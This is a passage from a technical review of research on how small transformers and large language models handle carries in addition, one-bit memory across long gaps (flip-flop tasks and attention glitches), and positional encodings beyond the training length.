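| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The carry from the units turns the 9 in the tens into a 0. But the tens digits sum to only 9 on their own, so this method carries nothing to the hundreds, and the answer comes out as 0901. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that an earlier one-layer model gave this wrong answer.

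*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) had described that model, which had three attention heads and added five-digit numbers. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head handles the pair of digits at that place. Another determines whether the next pair to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third checks for a carry one place further right. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward network then looks up the answer among the $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ possible combinations, though they didn't test this.

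This is slightly better than the method in the table because a carry can cross one 9, though it still can't cross two. Working through the 2023 paper's pseudocode by hand gives 0001 for 555 + 446, with only the leading digit wrong.

The error rate also supports this version. A method that used only pair sums and single carries would get about 17 percent of random five-digit sums wrong, while one that could carry across one 9 but not two would get 1.35 percent wrong. When Quirke and colleagues reproduced the one-layer model, it made 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26 percent. A model that fails on nearly every longer cascade and gets nearly everything else right should therefore reach about 99 percent accuracy.

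This weakness comes from a misapplied mechanism, and it also appeared in a second one-layer model with a different seed, optimizer and answer format. The sorting networks, by contrast, split into two types depending on the seed.

### Carry, no carry, or not yet known

A model that writes the leading digit first needs a way to handle a 9 before it knows what will arrive from the right. Quirke and colleagues propose that more accurate models give each pair one of three values:

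- 0 if the pair sums to 8 or less, so it can't produce a carry,
- 1 if it sums to 10 or more, so it certainly does,
- U, for uncertain, if it sums to 9.

At the units place, a sum of 9 counts as 0 because no carry can arrive from the right. *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration* (2026) uses the same three categories in the mathematics of carries, where a digit can generate a carry, propagate one or kill it.

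To combine a higher place with the places below it, the proposed rule, called TriAdd, keeps the higher place's value if that is 0 or 1. If it is U, the result is the value of the lower places, which can itself be U. With $\oplus$ for the rule and $Y$ for the lower value, this gives

$$0 \oplus Y = 0, \qquad 1 \oplus Y = 1, \qquad U \oplus Y = Y.$$

For 555 + 446, it works like this:

1. From left to right, the three pairs have the values U, U and 1.
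2. The hundreds and tens combine to U, because both are uncertain.
3. Combining that U with the 1 from the units gives 1. A carry leaves the hundreds, and the answer starts with 1.
4. The tens and units combine to 1, so the hundreds digit is 9 + 1, written as 0.
5. The units alone give 1, so the tens digit is also 0. The units digit is 1, and the answer is 1001.

For 555 + 444, the units pair has the value 0, so every uncertain value resolves to 0 and the answer is 0999. The rule summarizes a run of 9s of any length with one of three values, and it can process the digits in the order the model reads them.

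Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small models, nearly all with two to four layers, to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60 percent of the training examples to include more hard cases, for instance by changing random digits of one number so that each summed to 9 with the matching digit of the other. Twenty-nine models made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned: 13 of the 16 addition models, 2 of the 7 subtraction models and 14 of the 23 mixed models. They report that accurate models can solve sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, in which a carry crosses nine 9s.

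In random ten-digit sums, a carry passes through six or more columns whose digits sum to 9 about twice in a million questions. If the test questions were random, as the one-layer model's error rate suggests, a model could get all of these wrong and still meet the error threshold. The individual examples are therefore better evidence of how a model handles long cascades than the overall score.

### What the causal tests confirmed

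In all 27 accurate addition and mixed models, an automated search found the components that the proposed method requires. The attention head that performed each task varied from model to model, and some models also computed single carries that the method doesn't need.

Quirke and colleagues then tested two addition models and two mixed models with *activation patching*, in which they copied part of the internal state from a run on one sum into a run on another. When they swapped only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. Control swaps that left the carry unchanged did not do this. The carry reached the answer through several heads, none of which was necessary by itself. This is good evidence that the models work out carries that cross several places, which earlier work had not confirmed.

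The evidence for the third value is less direct. The outputs of the relevant heads form three clusters, one each for 0, 1 and U. But according to the patching results, the signal from each pair has two values, carry or no carry, and the model resolves the cascade later, near where it writes the answer. The tests also didn't identify any head that selects the pair deciding the carry.

Another test kept only the components on the circuit map and replaced the rest with their average outputs. In a five-digit addition model, keeping the 48 mapped components out of 152 preserved 94 percent of the original accuracy, while keeping 48 random ones preserved none. With a harsher replacement method, the mapped components preserved 62 percent.

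The map was less complete for subtraction than for addition. The proposed method for subtraction is similar, with a *borrow* in place of a carry and equal digits as the uncertain case, but the model also has to work out the sign. For example, 325 − 129 is 196 and 325 − 329 is −4, so changing one digit of the question can change every digit of the answer. When the researchers kept only the mapped components of the six-digit mixed model, it retained 89 percent of its accuracy on addition, but about 50 percent on subtractions with positive answers and 37 percent on those with negative answers.

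They traced the loss to a group of heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94 percent. The search had missed these heads because it switched off one at a time, and the others could compensate. Ablation can therefore make a redundant component look irrelevant, which is a problem for anyone using it to look for special-case mechanisms. It remains unknown where the model resolves the borrow before these heads deliver it.

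Five of the seven models that learned only subtraction also fell short on accuracy, making between 487 and 6,672 errors per million. Two six-digit models with the same design and training length, but different seeds, made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. An early model also answered −000000 instead of +000000 when both numbers were equal, which happens once in a million random six-digit questions. The researchers raised the share of such questions in the training data to 0.6 percent.

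### More layers or more cascades

The accurate models have more layers than the 2023 model, and they also trained on enriched data. Although cascades are rare in random sums, the enrichment alone doesn't explain the accuracy, because Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to the training data of their one-layer model, and it still failed on them. Quirke and colleagues also report that giving the model more hard examples sped up training without lowering the final loss. Adding heads to the single layer didn't help, and neither did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that lowered the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each.

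*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison of depth, with one-layer and two-layer models trained on the same ordinary three-digit sums from six random starts each. All the two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but none of the one-layer models did. In the two-layer models, the first layer mainly added each pair of digits. The second layer's attention determined where a carry was needed, and its feed-forward network added the 1. With that network switched off, the models still got sums without carries mostly right, but digits that needed a carry were usually too low by exactly 1.

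Kruthoff's sums all stayed below 1,000, so a carry could pass through at most one column whose digits add up to 9. This happens in 20,250 of the 500,500 possible questions, or 4 percent, so it isn't rare. His experiment shows that depth helps even when the training data has plenty of examples, but it didn't test long chains of carries.

None of these studies tested the effect of enrichment by training two-layer models on random and on enriched data and comparing them on long cascades. There is still a strong argument that enrichment matters, because long cascades are rare in random sums. A ten-digit model that trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 64 trained on about 2.6 million sums. If these were purely random, a carry would be expected to cross four or more 9s about 700 times, six or more about five times and nine only about 0.001 times. A model might not need the longest cascades if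 it learned a general rule from short ones, and the missing experiment would test whether it does.

The one-layer model failed because it had too few layers or heads to follow a longer cascade, not just because such cascades were rare. Their rarity limited the failures to about one sum in 75.

### Numbers longer than any in training

Making the numbers longer causes a different problem. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best run added 100-digit numbers with more than 98 percent accuracy. That was 2.5 times the training length, a record for addition at the time.

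Their models read and wrote numbers backwards, starting with the units. Each answer digit then depends only on one pair of digits and the carry from the step before, so the model doesn't have to look ahead. They also gave digits in the same place the same letter, turning 42 + 39 = 81 into a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and used a positional encoding suited to longer inputs. Without the letters, all the models failed on longer numbers.

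Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right pair of digits to add, rather than handling carries. Errors were about equally common with and without carries. Models trained without the labels on numbers of up to 10 digits often failed on 11-digit numbers because they added digits next to the correct ones.

The results also depended heavily on chance. Ten runs with the same data in the same order, but different starting weights, all reached nearly zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, yet their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing only the order of the data also made a large difference. Larger models weren't reliably better, and one with 5 million parameters reached 80 percent accuracy at 100 digits and beat one with 268 million. Longer training examples helped, since training on up to 10 digits didn't extend to longer numbers,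 while training on up to 30 extended to 45.

A later method, Abacus, gives each digit a position number according to its place in its own number. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists its accuracy as 97.9 percent on 100-digit sums after training on 20 digits. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) extended the same idea to sums of many numbers. The models were trained on 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and the median model got at least 90 percent of sums entirely right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits.

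Their method makes each step of a long problem resemble a step of a short one. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, with their digits reversed, so it adds only two numbers at a time. Digits with the same place value share one position number, and a second position number identifies which of the numbers to add next. During training, both kinds of position number start from random offsets, so the higher ones get some training. Models that used the running totals without the shared positions failed completely at adding 13 numbers of 13 digits. The method also worked for multiplication, though less well. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the median model got at least 78 percent of products right for sizes up to 20 by 15 digits.

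Another approach is to train the model on longer examples. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) started with a model trained on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and repeated this with longer and longer numbers. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits, without changes to the architecture or the positional encoding. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), training on longer versions of related tasks, such as marking where carries occur, extended the length at which ordinary addition worked, although results still differed noticeably between seeds.

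High accuracy on long random numbers is weak evidence that a model can handle long cascades of carries, because random sums rarely contain them. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 random sums at each length, and at 100 digits such a set contains on average fewer than one sum in which a carry crosses five 9s. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that a few training runs of the Neural GPU, an older design, handled binary numbers of 2,000 digits, but that every trained model failed on some highly structured, symmetric examples with only a few digits.

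### Carries in large language models

Some general-purpose language models have trouble with the same sums as the small one-layer network. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write numbers one digit at a time. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. When the tens digits of two three-digit numbers didn't sum to 9, the models nearly always got the hundreds digit right. When they did sum to 9, as in 246 + 155 or 256 + 142, both made many more errors.

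The proposed explanation is that these models look only one digit ahead. When the models were writing the hundreds digit, a simple classifier could recover the units digit from their internal state less than 24 percent of the time, but could recover the tens digit much more often. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one digit ahead, and guessing whether to carry when the next two digits sum to 9, would give 97.4 percent accuracy on the first digit, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 percent they measured. But that calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the predicted accuracy to 95 percent. The models did somewhat better than that in most of the tests, so they may have picked up some information about the units.

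Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest a more gradual picture. They gave the open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and calculated, for each place, how much value was arriving from the right:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the digit sum one place to the right, $r_2$ the sum two places to the right, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. Errors were common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. Wen and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well by assuming that the model estimates $\Phi$ with random noise of about 0.05 and then rounds down.

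This explains why cascades are hard for such a model. For the hundreds digit of 555 + 446, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, and for 555 + 444 it is 0.99. A run of $k$ 9s brings $\Phi$ to within $10^{-k}$ of a whole number. If the same noise applied to 555 + 446, the model would miss the carry about 42 percent of the time. The model uses the same mechanism for every sum, and it fails when a sum requires more precision than the model has. Carry estimates also seemed to be the weak point when the researchers tried to correct the model's answers using its internal state. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, compared with only 90.5 percent for the true digit sum.

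*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a dial-like structure in the internal states of a small transformer doing multiplication, where a carry can take many values. The states formed clear rings for digit places whose incoming carry varied widely, but only arcs or partial shapes for the lowest places, where few carry values are possible.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a different combination of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Another used what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. In principle, this avoids passing a carry along, as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. A larger error should make the answer wrong by ten.

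The table's entries are narrow, but the circuit as a whole isn't a special-case mechanism, because they feed into a common procedure that the model uses in many contexts. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to only 2 in 100 pairs of final digits, yet it was also active in texts that never mention addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, this entry helped produce the final 5 of 1995, and replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Quirke and colleagues, however, call the circuits "bespoke" and contrast them with the general method in their own models.

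Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, shows similar reuse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in it that track the ones and tens digits of a sum, matching features Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues showing that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

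## Remembering one bit across long gaps

In 99,999 + 1, a single bit of information, the carry, has to survive a run of 9s. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, isolated this kind of memory in a task without arithmetic. They named it after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each string consists of instructions followed by bits, for example:

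`w 0 i 1 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1`

The instruction `w` means to write its bit to memory, `i` means to ignore its bit, and `r` means to output the bit written last. Here the answer is 1. Finding the latest `w` and copying the bit after it solves every string. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can do this for any fixed length.

Every string has 256 instructions, starting with a write and ending with a read. In training, each of the other instructions is an ignore with probability 0.8, a write with probability 0.1 and a read with probability 0.1. The chance that 100 of these instructions in a row contain no write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. A *sparse* test set has 98 percent ignores and 1 percent writes, which raises that chance to $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. A *dense* test set has only 10 percent ignores, and its strings average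 about 115 writes, compared with 26 in training.

A training run of 160,000 strings has about 4.2 million reads. Only about 70 of them come 100 or more instructions after the latest write, and the chance that even one comes 200 or more after it is below 1 in 1,000. In the sparse test set, about a quarter of the reads come at least 100 instructions after the latest write. One setting of the data generator determines these frequencies, independently of any network's errors. Training and test strings are equally long, so string length can't explain the errors.

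### Perfect scores and scattered errors

The main network was a transformer with 19 million parameters, six layers and eight heads per layer. After training, it made no errors on about 26,500 reads in new strings of the ordinary kind, but it made errors on the sparse and dense test sets, which had about 350,000 reads each. Liu and colleagues call these errors *attention glitches*.

The error rates differed widely between seeds, and changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data altered them. They also rose and fell between checkpoints of the same run, while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed flat.

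An LSTM, an older type of network, made no errors on either test set in any of 100 runs. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and received a twentieth of the training. LSTMs are *recurrent* networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed-size internal state from each step to the next.

### Three possible causes

The transformer made errors even on dense strings, where the latest write is nearly always close, and the six-layer network got most sparse strings right. Neither result fits the simplest explanation, that the transformer uses only the most recent symbols and guesses when they don't include a write. That would explain errors after long gaps, but it would also produce far more errors on sparse strings than the network made.

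The errors of a weaker network in *PaTH Attention* (2025) are, however, consistent with short-context guessing. This one-layer transformer used *rotary encoding*, which rotates query and key vectors so that attention scores depend on relative distance. It got 6.9 percent of ordinary reads and 40.3 percent of sparse reads wrong. A network that saw only the last 18 instructions, and guessed when they didn't contain the answer, would get about 7.0 and 39.6 percent wrong.

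The second candidate is attention dilution, the loss of weight on the right token as competitors add up. Dilution by irrelevant symbols should hardly change on sparse strings, because they are no longer than training strings and the number of instructions other than writes rises only from about 230 to 252. Dilution may matter more on dense strings, which have over four times as many writes as training strings. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can filter out the content of ignored symbols after attending to them, in which case only the writes compete for attention.

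The third explanation concerns ties. All writes of the same bit look alike, so the network needs position to tell which came last, but a preference for recent symbols also favours recent distractors. Suppose a head gives every write a bonus $B$ and subtracts $s$ for each instruction of distance. If the latest write is $g$ instructions back and the previous write is $d$ further back, the latest write leads

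$$\text{a distractor next to the read by about } B - sg, \qquad \text{the previous write by } sd.$$

For the latest write to score 3 higher than a write directly before it, the head needs $s = 3$. The bonus must then exceed 30 to cover a gap of 10, which is typical in training, and 300 to cover a gap of 100. Training puts strong pressure on the bonus to reach 30 but almost none to reach 300. A small $s$ would make the head mix up writes on dense strings, while a large $s$ would make it lose the write on sparse ones.

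Liu and colleagues prove a related result for one-layer networks in which position is encoded as a number that grows steadily along the string. The attention score includes a term proportional to the product of the positions of the two tokens being compared. On long enough strings, a positive coefficient on this term makes the network attend more to a recent distractor than to a distant write, and a negative one makes it attend more to an old write than to a new one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero avoids both errors at every length, and training is unlikely to produce that.

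*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) uses formal language theory to show that, with fixed numerical precision, ordinary soft attention is no more expressive than an idealized attention that picks the *earliest* of several tied candidates. The flip-flop task needs the latest, and the paper suggests that this mismatch is why transformers struggle with the task and why encodings that favour recent tokens may help. The two-layer construction doesn't contradict this result, because its attention scores must become larger and more precise as strings get longer.

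Tie-breaking accounts for both kinds of error, so it explains more than the other two. But its simplest form predicts that errors begin beyond a certain gap length, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the main network's errors were spread over many gap lengths. A network with 48 heads probably combines several imperfect lookups.

### Training on the rare strings

The most effective remedy was to put the rare strings into the training data. Trained on equal shares of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, the same 19-million-parameter network made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and 6 of 25 runs made none. The network was therefore large enough for the task, and a shortage of examples caused most of the errors. Some errors had another cause, since the other 19 runs still made errors even though long gaps were now common in the training data.

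Other changes helped less. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all, and these were their main findings:

- Training for longer, or on up to ten times as many ordinary strings, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.
- Across 64 combinations of depth, width and number of heads, larger networks weren't consistently better or worse.
- Randomly zeroing half of each symbol's vector during training cut sparse errors about a hundredfold.
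- Fixed positional encodings helped on dense strings, with no clear benefit on sparse ones.

*Attention sharpening*, which adds a penalty to the loss when a head spreads its weight over many tokens, reduced errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Some of the sharpened networks put nearly all their attention on the wrong write, often an early one. This suggests that dilution was not the only problem.

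### Measuring distance among the writes alone

Later work changed the attention mechanism. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared nine designs of four-layer transformer that differed in how they handled position or filtered out irrelevant tokens. All were perfect on ordinary strings. The table shows the percentage of test strings that each of five designs got entirely right, averaged over four seeds.

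| How the network handles position | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 72.8 |
| Forget gate that fades older tokens | 100 | 93.4 |
| Threshold first, then distance (TRA) | 100 | 100 |

The first and third rows fit the tie-breaking explanation well. Without a positional encoding, the network can find writes across long gaps but can't reliably identify the latest of many. With rotary encoding, it can identify the latest but misses some distant writes.

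Opper and colleagues blame standard attention for combining relevance and distance as if they were independent. Their method, threshold relative attention, first removes every token whose relevance score is below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. If only writes pass the threshold, the latest write is always the nearest remaining token, whether 2 or 200 distractors follow it. A long gap is then the same to the network as a short one, which training has covered thoroughly.

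In a second task, the networks had to find the symbol after the first or last occurrence of a trigger. They were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 51 to 500. The rotary network found the symbol after the first occurrence 99 percent of the time, but the symbol after the last only 38 percent of the time. The network with threshold relative attention scored 96 percent for the first occurrence and nearly 100 percent for the last.

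*PaTH Attention* instead lets each token between a key and a query change how well the two match, by an amount that depends on the token's content. A new write can therefore suppress an older one, while ignored symbols leave it unchanged. This reduced the one-layer network's error rate on sparse strings from 40.3 to 0.0001 percent. The rotary version already failed on ordinary strings, so the improvement reflects both what one layer can compute and how it handles rare inputs.

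The kind of string that causes errors can depend on the experiment. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that rotary models did better on the sparse version, the reverse of the two results above. It also reports that ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance, solved both versions almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues had tried ALiBi in 2023, but it did not eliminate the errors.

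A forget gate suits the flip-flop task because each new write makes all the older ones obsolete. Other kinds of memory need more selective deletion. For example, a backspace removes the last letter typed but keeps the earlier ones. A gate that fades the last letter fades the earlier ones too. In *First Passage Attention*, Yuxuan Liu (2026) designed an attention head that can drop a recent item and keep older ones. On a task of this type, one-layer networks with such heads succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, while those with rotary encoding or a forget gate never succeeded.

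### Why recurrence helps

To carry a bit across a gap of 200 instructions, an LSTM repeats one operation 200 times, leaving the stored 0 or 1 unchanged when the next instruction isn't a write. Nearly every training string contains many examples of this operation. The complete string may be extremely rare, but all the steps the network needs are common, and as with the sorting networks, the frequency of the parts matters more than that of the whole input.

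*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives a reason why recurrent networks learn these steps. They must keep everything they need from the past in a single state, which encourages them to update it as soon as information arrives. On several state-tracking tasks, transformers learned one fixed length fairly efficiently but needed much more data to handle several lengths, even when the training data included all of them.

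Some recurrent designs still make errors. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), networks based on Mamba 2, a newer recurrent-style architecture, reached 100 percent accuracy on ordinary flip-flop strings. Outside the training distribution, the one-layer version scored 96.25 percent and the two-layer version 99.05 percent. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence extended the lengths at which models could track a state, and that larger transformers of fixed depth didn't achieve comparable gains. On much longer sequences, though, accuracy still approached chance. Small errors in copying the state at each step could cause this by accumulating until the state is lost.

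Adding a recurrent part to a transformer doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) found that the attention part learned shortcuts that failed on longer inputs. When the researchers delayed training that part, the network kept its ability to track a state. Similarly, in the sorting networks, the layer that developed first could determine the solution.

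### An ordinary lookup with too little margin

The glitches most likely come from a misapplied mechanism, in which the network uses its ordinary lookup on strings where attention favors the correct write too little or not at all. If the network lacked a mechanism for long gaps, its accuracy after them would be near chance, but it is usually correct. There is also no sign of a separate computation for long gaps. Changing how attention combines relevance and distance can move the errors from sparse to dense strings or remove them, which suggests that the lookup causes them.

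About 70 relevant reads in 4.2 million put very little pressure on the margin at long gaps, so it can change from one seed or checkpoint to the next without noticeably affecting the training loss. Variation between seeds therefore need not mean that a mechanism is missing. None of these studies tested directly whether, in the 19-million-parameter network, the heads that retrieve the bit across short gaps also cause the errors across long ones. Anyone who controls the input can create a long gap, but because the errors are irregular, they would still have to search for a string that causes one.

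In 2023, Liu and colleagues saw similar errors in language models of up to 20 billion parameters. They replaced the writes with sentences such as "Alice turns the light off" and the distractors with Bob eating fruit. Larger models did better, but all of them got worse as the text grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They suppose that small errors in attention accumulate, and that the answer is wrong once the total crosses a threshold. If the error can point in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy reduces to

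$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task and $r$ is a noise rate. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. The model works almost perfectly until its margin runs out.

The general formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts well, and better than a formula that assumes a constant chance of error at each step. It deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. Raju and Netrapalli measured only the models' answers, so the good fit supports the idea of a shrinking margin but doesn't show that the errors arise in attention.

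Copying can fail in a similar way. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to carry out programs in a small programming language, one step at a time. It made no errors on test programs that took up to 7,552 steps, although the training programs took at most 128. They also trained it on data with fewer long copying steps, to show what happens when training covers too little. One test then required a copy of 52 entries, longer than any in that training data. The network copied the first 107 tokens correctly, replaced the object name obj47 with obj182, and copied the remaining 200 or so tokens correctly. The result was still valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught the error.

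Xu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the dozens of similar names nearby. But obj47, the correct name, wasn't among the network's ten most likely predictions, although it appeared in the input. If attention had only spread too thinly over the right entry and its competitors, obj47 should have remained a strong candidate. The error looks more like attention concentrating on the wrong entry, as in the flip-flop networks with sharpened attention. This is only one example, though, and Xu and colleagues didn't report where the attention went. The main model, whose training included long copies with distracting names, predicts obj47.

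## Positions beyond the training length

When an input is longer than any in training, its later tokens occupy positions the network has never processed, some pairs of tokens are further apart than any in training, and attention is divided among more tokens. Which of these changes causes errors depends partly on the positional encoding.

### How the main encodings work

Suppose a token at position $n$ collects information from an earlier token at position $t$, and call their vectors $x_n$ and $x_t$. Two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, turn these into a query and a key. Leaving out a constant factor, the main encodings compute the attention score as follows:

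| Encoding | Attention score |
|---|---|
| None | $(W_Q x_n)^\top W_K x_t$ |
| Learned table | $(W_Q (x_n + p_n))^\top W_K (x_t + p_t)$, with learned rows $p$ |
| Sinusoidal | the same, but each $p_t$ consists of fixed values $\sin(t\theta_i)$ and $\cos(t\theta_i)$ |
| Rotary | $(R_n W_Q x_n)^\top R_t W_K x_t$, where $R_t$ is a rotation |
| ALiBi | $(W_Q x_n)^\top W_K x_t - s\,(n-t)$, with a fixed slope $s$ |
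| T5 bias | $(W_Q x_n)^\top W_K x_t + b_{n-t}$, with learned numbers $b$ |

A *learned table* has one row for each position, and training adjusts the rows like any other parameters. GPT-2's table has 1,024 rows, so GPT-2 can't process a text longer than 1,024 tokens. The *sinusoidal* encoding of the original 2017 transformer instead uses fixed waves, which have a value at every position. Their frequencies $\theta_i$ range from 1 radian per position down to about 1/10,000 radian per position.

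*Rotary encoding* uses the same speeds but rotates the queries and keys. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns pair $i$ of a token at position $t$ by the angle $t\theta_i$. Two lines show that the score then depends on position only through relative distance:

$$(R_n W_Q x_n)^\top R_t W_K x_t = (W_Q x_n)^\top R_n^\top R_t\, W_K x_t$$

$$R_n^\top R_t = R_{t-n}$$

The second line holds because $R_n^\top$ turns a vector back by $n$ steps and $R_t$ turns it forward by $t$. Moving both tokens 1,000 places along the text leaves the score unchanged.

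The T5 bias, named after a Google language model, has a learned number for each distance up to some limit, and all distances beyond it share one number.

### Untrained rows and a fixed position

Singh and colleagues compared encodings on a task in which only position matters. The input is a random sequence drawn from a set of 20 symbols, and the network has to output the symbol a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained a network with one layer and one head on about a million sequences of 8 to 16 symbols.

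When the target was one place back, networks with rotary encoding and networks with a learned table were both perfect at the training lengths. At length 48, the learned table scored about 0.07 and rotary encoding scored 0.83, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The learned table had already failed at the first unseen lengths.

The table had spare rows for the longer tests, but no training sequence used them, so they never received a gradient. If positions start at 0 and the target is two places back, the last symbol in a sequence of 48 uses row 47 and the target uses row 45. Both rows are untrained, and nothing in the attention score identifies the target as the right choice.

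The head attends most to one position inside the trained range, however long the sequence is. Singh and colleagues call this *position pinning*. It is easy to see with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step. Weight decay brings the untrained rows close to zero, so the query contains almost no information about position. Any preference for a position must then come from the trained rows on the key side, which are the same at every length. With strong weight decay, the most-attended position averaged 12.7, close to the target's position in the longest training sequences, which was 13. Without weight decay, it averaged 7.3 and varied more between seeds. Accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.10 in both cases.

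Singh and colleagues also tried to repair the table after training, but accuracy stayed at 0.05 to 0.06. Rescaling maps 48 positions onto 16 rows, so each row covers three symbols, and a head that learned to attend two rows back will attend six symbols back. Interpolating between rows has the same problem. Reusing the last trained row for every later position makes all those positions identical, so the head can't use position to distinguish the target from its neighbours.

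The clearest case so far of a missing mechanism affects only part of the input. A larger network, with two layers and four heads, was trained to copy the symbol three places back at every position. With a learned position table, its accuracy at lengths 24, 32 and 48 was 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37, close to the share of positions in those sequences that it had trained on (0.67, 0.50 and 0.33). The network still copied correctly at the trained positions, but its accuracy was near chance at the rest.

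### Why rotary accuracy fades

Even on long sequences, the rotary head keeps attending most to the right distance. For targets two or more places back, Singh and colleagues can explain why a new, longer distance doesn't overtake it. Averaged over random symbols, the score at distance $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i \cos\big((j-K)\,\theta_i\big),$$

where $K$ is the target distance and the weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1. At $j = K$ every cosine equals 1, which is the maximum. Another distance could match it only if all the rotations lined up again, and with many different speeds this didn't happen in the tested range.

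Attention dilution therefore causes the fall to 0.83. The target's weight at length $L$ closely followed $1/(\alpha + c(L-1))$, with $\alpha$ near 1. For a target one place back, the fitted curve falls to about 0.54 at length 48. This is still more weight than all the other symbols receive together, so the errors presumably come from sequences in which the target gets much less than the average.

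When the target was two places back, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to length 48, because attention diluted only about a third as fast. The immediate neighbour is a special case because the score is then highest at the last symbol's own position, and the head relies on the content of the symbols to avoid attending there. Doubling the length of the vectors to 128 nearly stopped the dilution, while splitting the original vectors among four heads lowered the peak attention at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30.

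A rotary encoding isn't enough by itself for a network to handle lengths beyond those in training. With the softmax removed and the raw scores used as weights, the network got 96 percent right at a training length but only 7 percent at length 48. Training had constrained the scores only at the distances it covered, and the scores at longer distances were large enough to overwhelm the answer.

ALiBi also depends only on distance. Its accuracy was about 0.97 with the neighbouring target, but only 0.11 to 0.13 with a target two places back. Its penalty grows with every step, so the symbol one place back always has an advantage over the symbol two places back, and the content of a random sequence can't make up for this. A single ALiBi head can't single out a distance of two even in a short sequence, so the failure has little to do with length. The T5 bias can single out that distance because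 it learns a separate number for each nearby distance. But its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 as sequences grew, because distant symbols all share one bias and their combined weight increases.

### Failures without unseen positions

If untrained positions were the only obstacle, training on all of them would remove it. Liu, Ash and colleagues tried this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a year before their flip-flop study. They trained transformers to track the state of simple machines that update their state with each symbol. One machine tracks *parity*, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and another tracks nested brackets.

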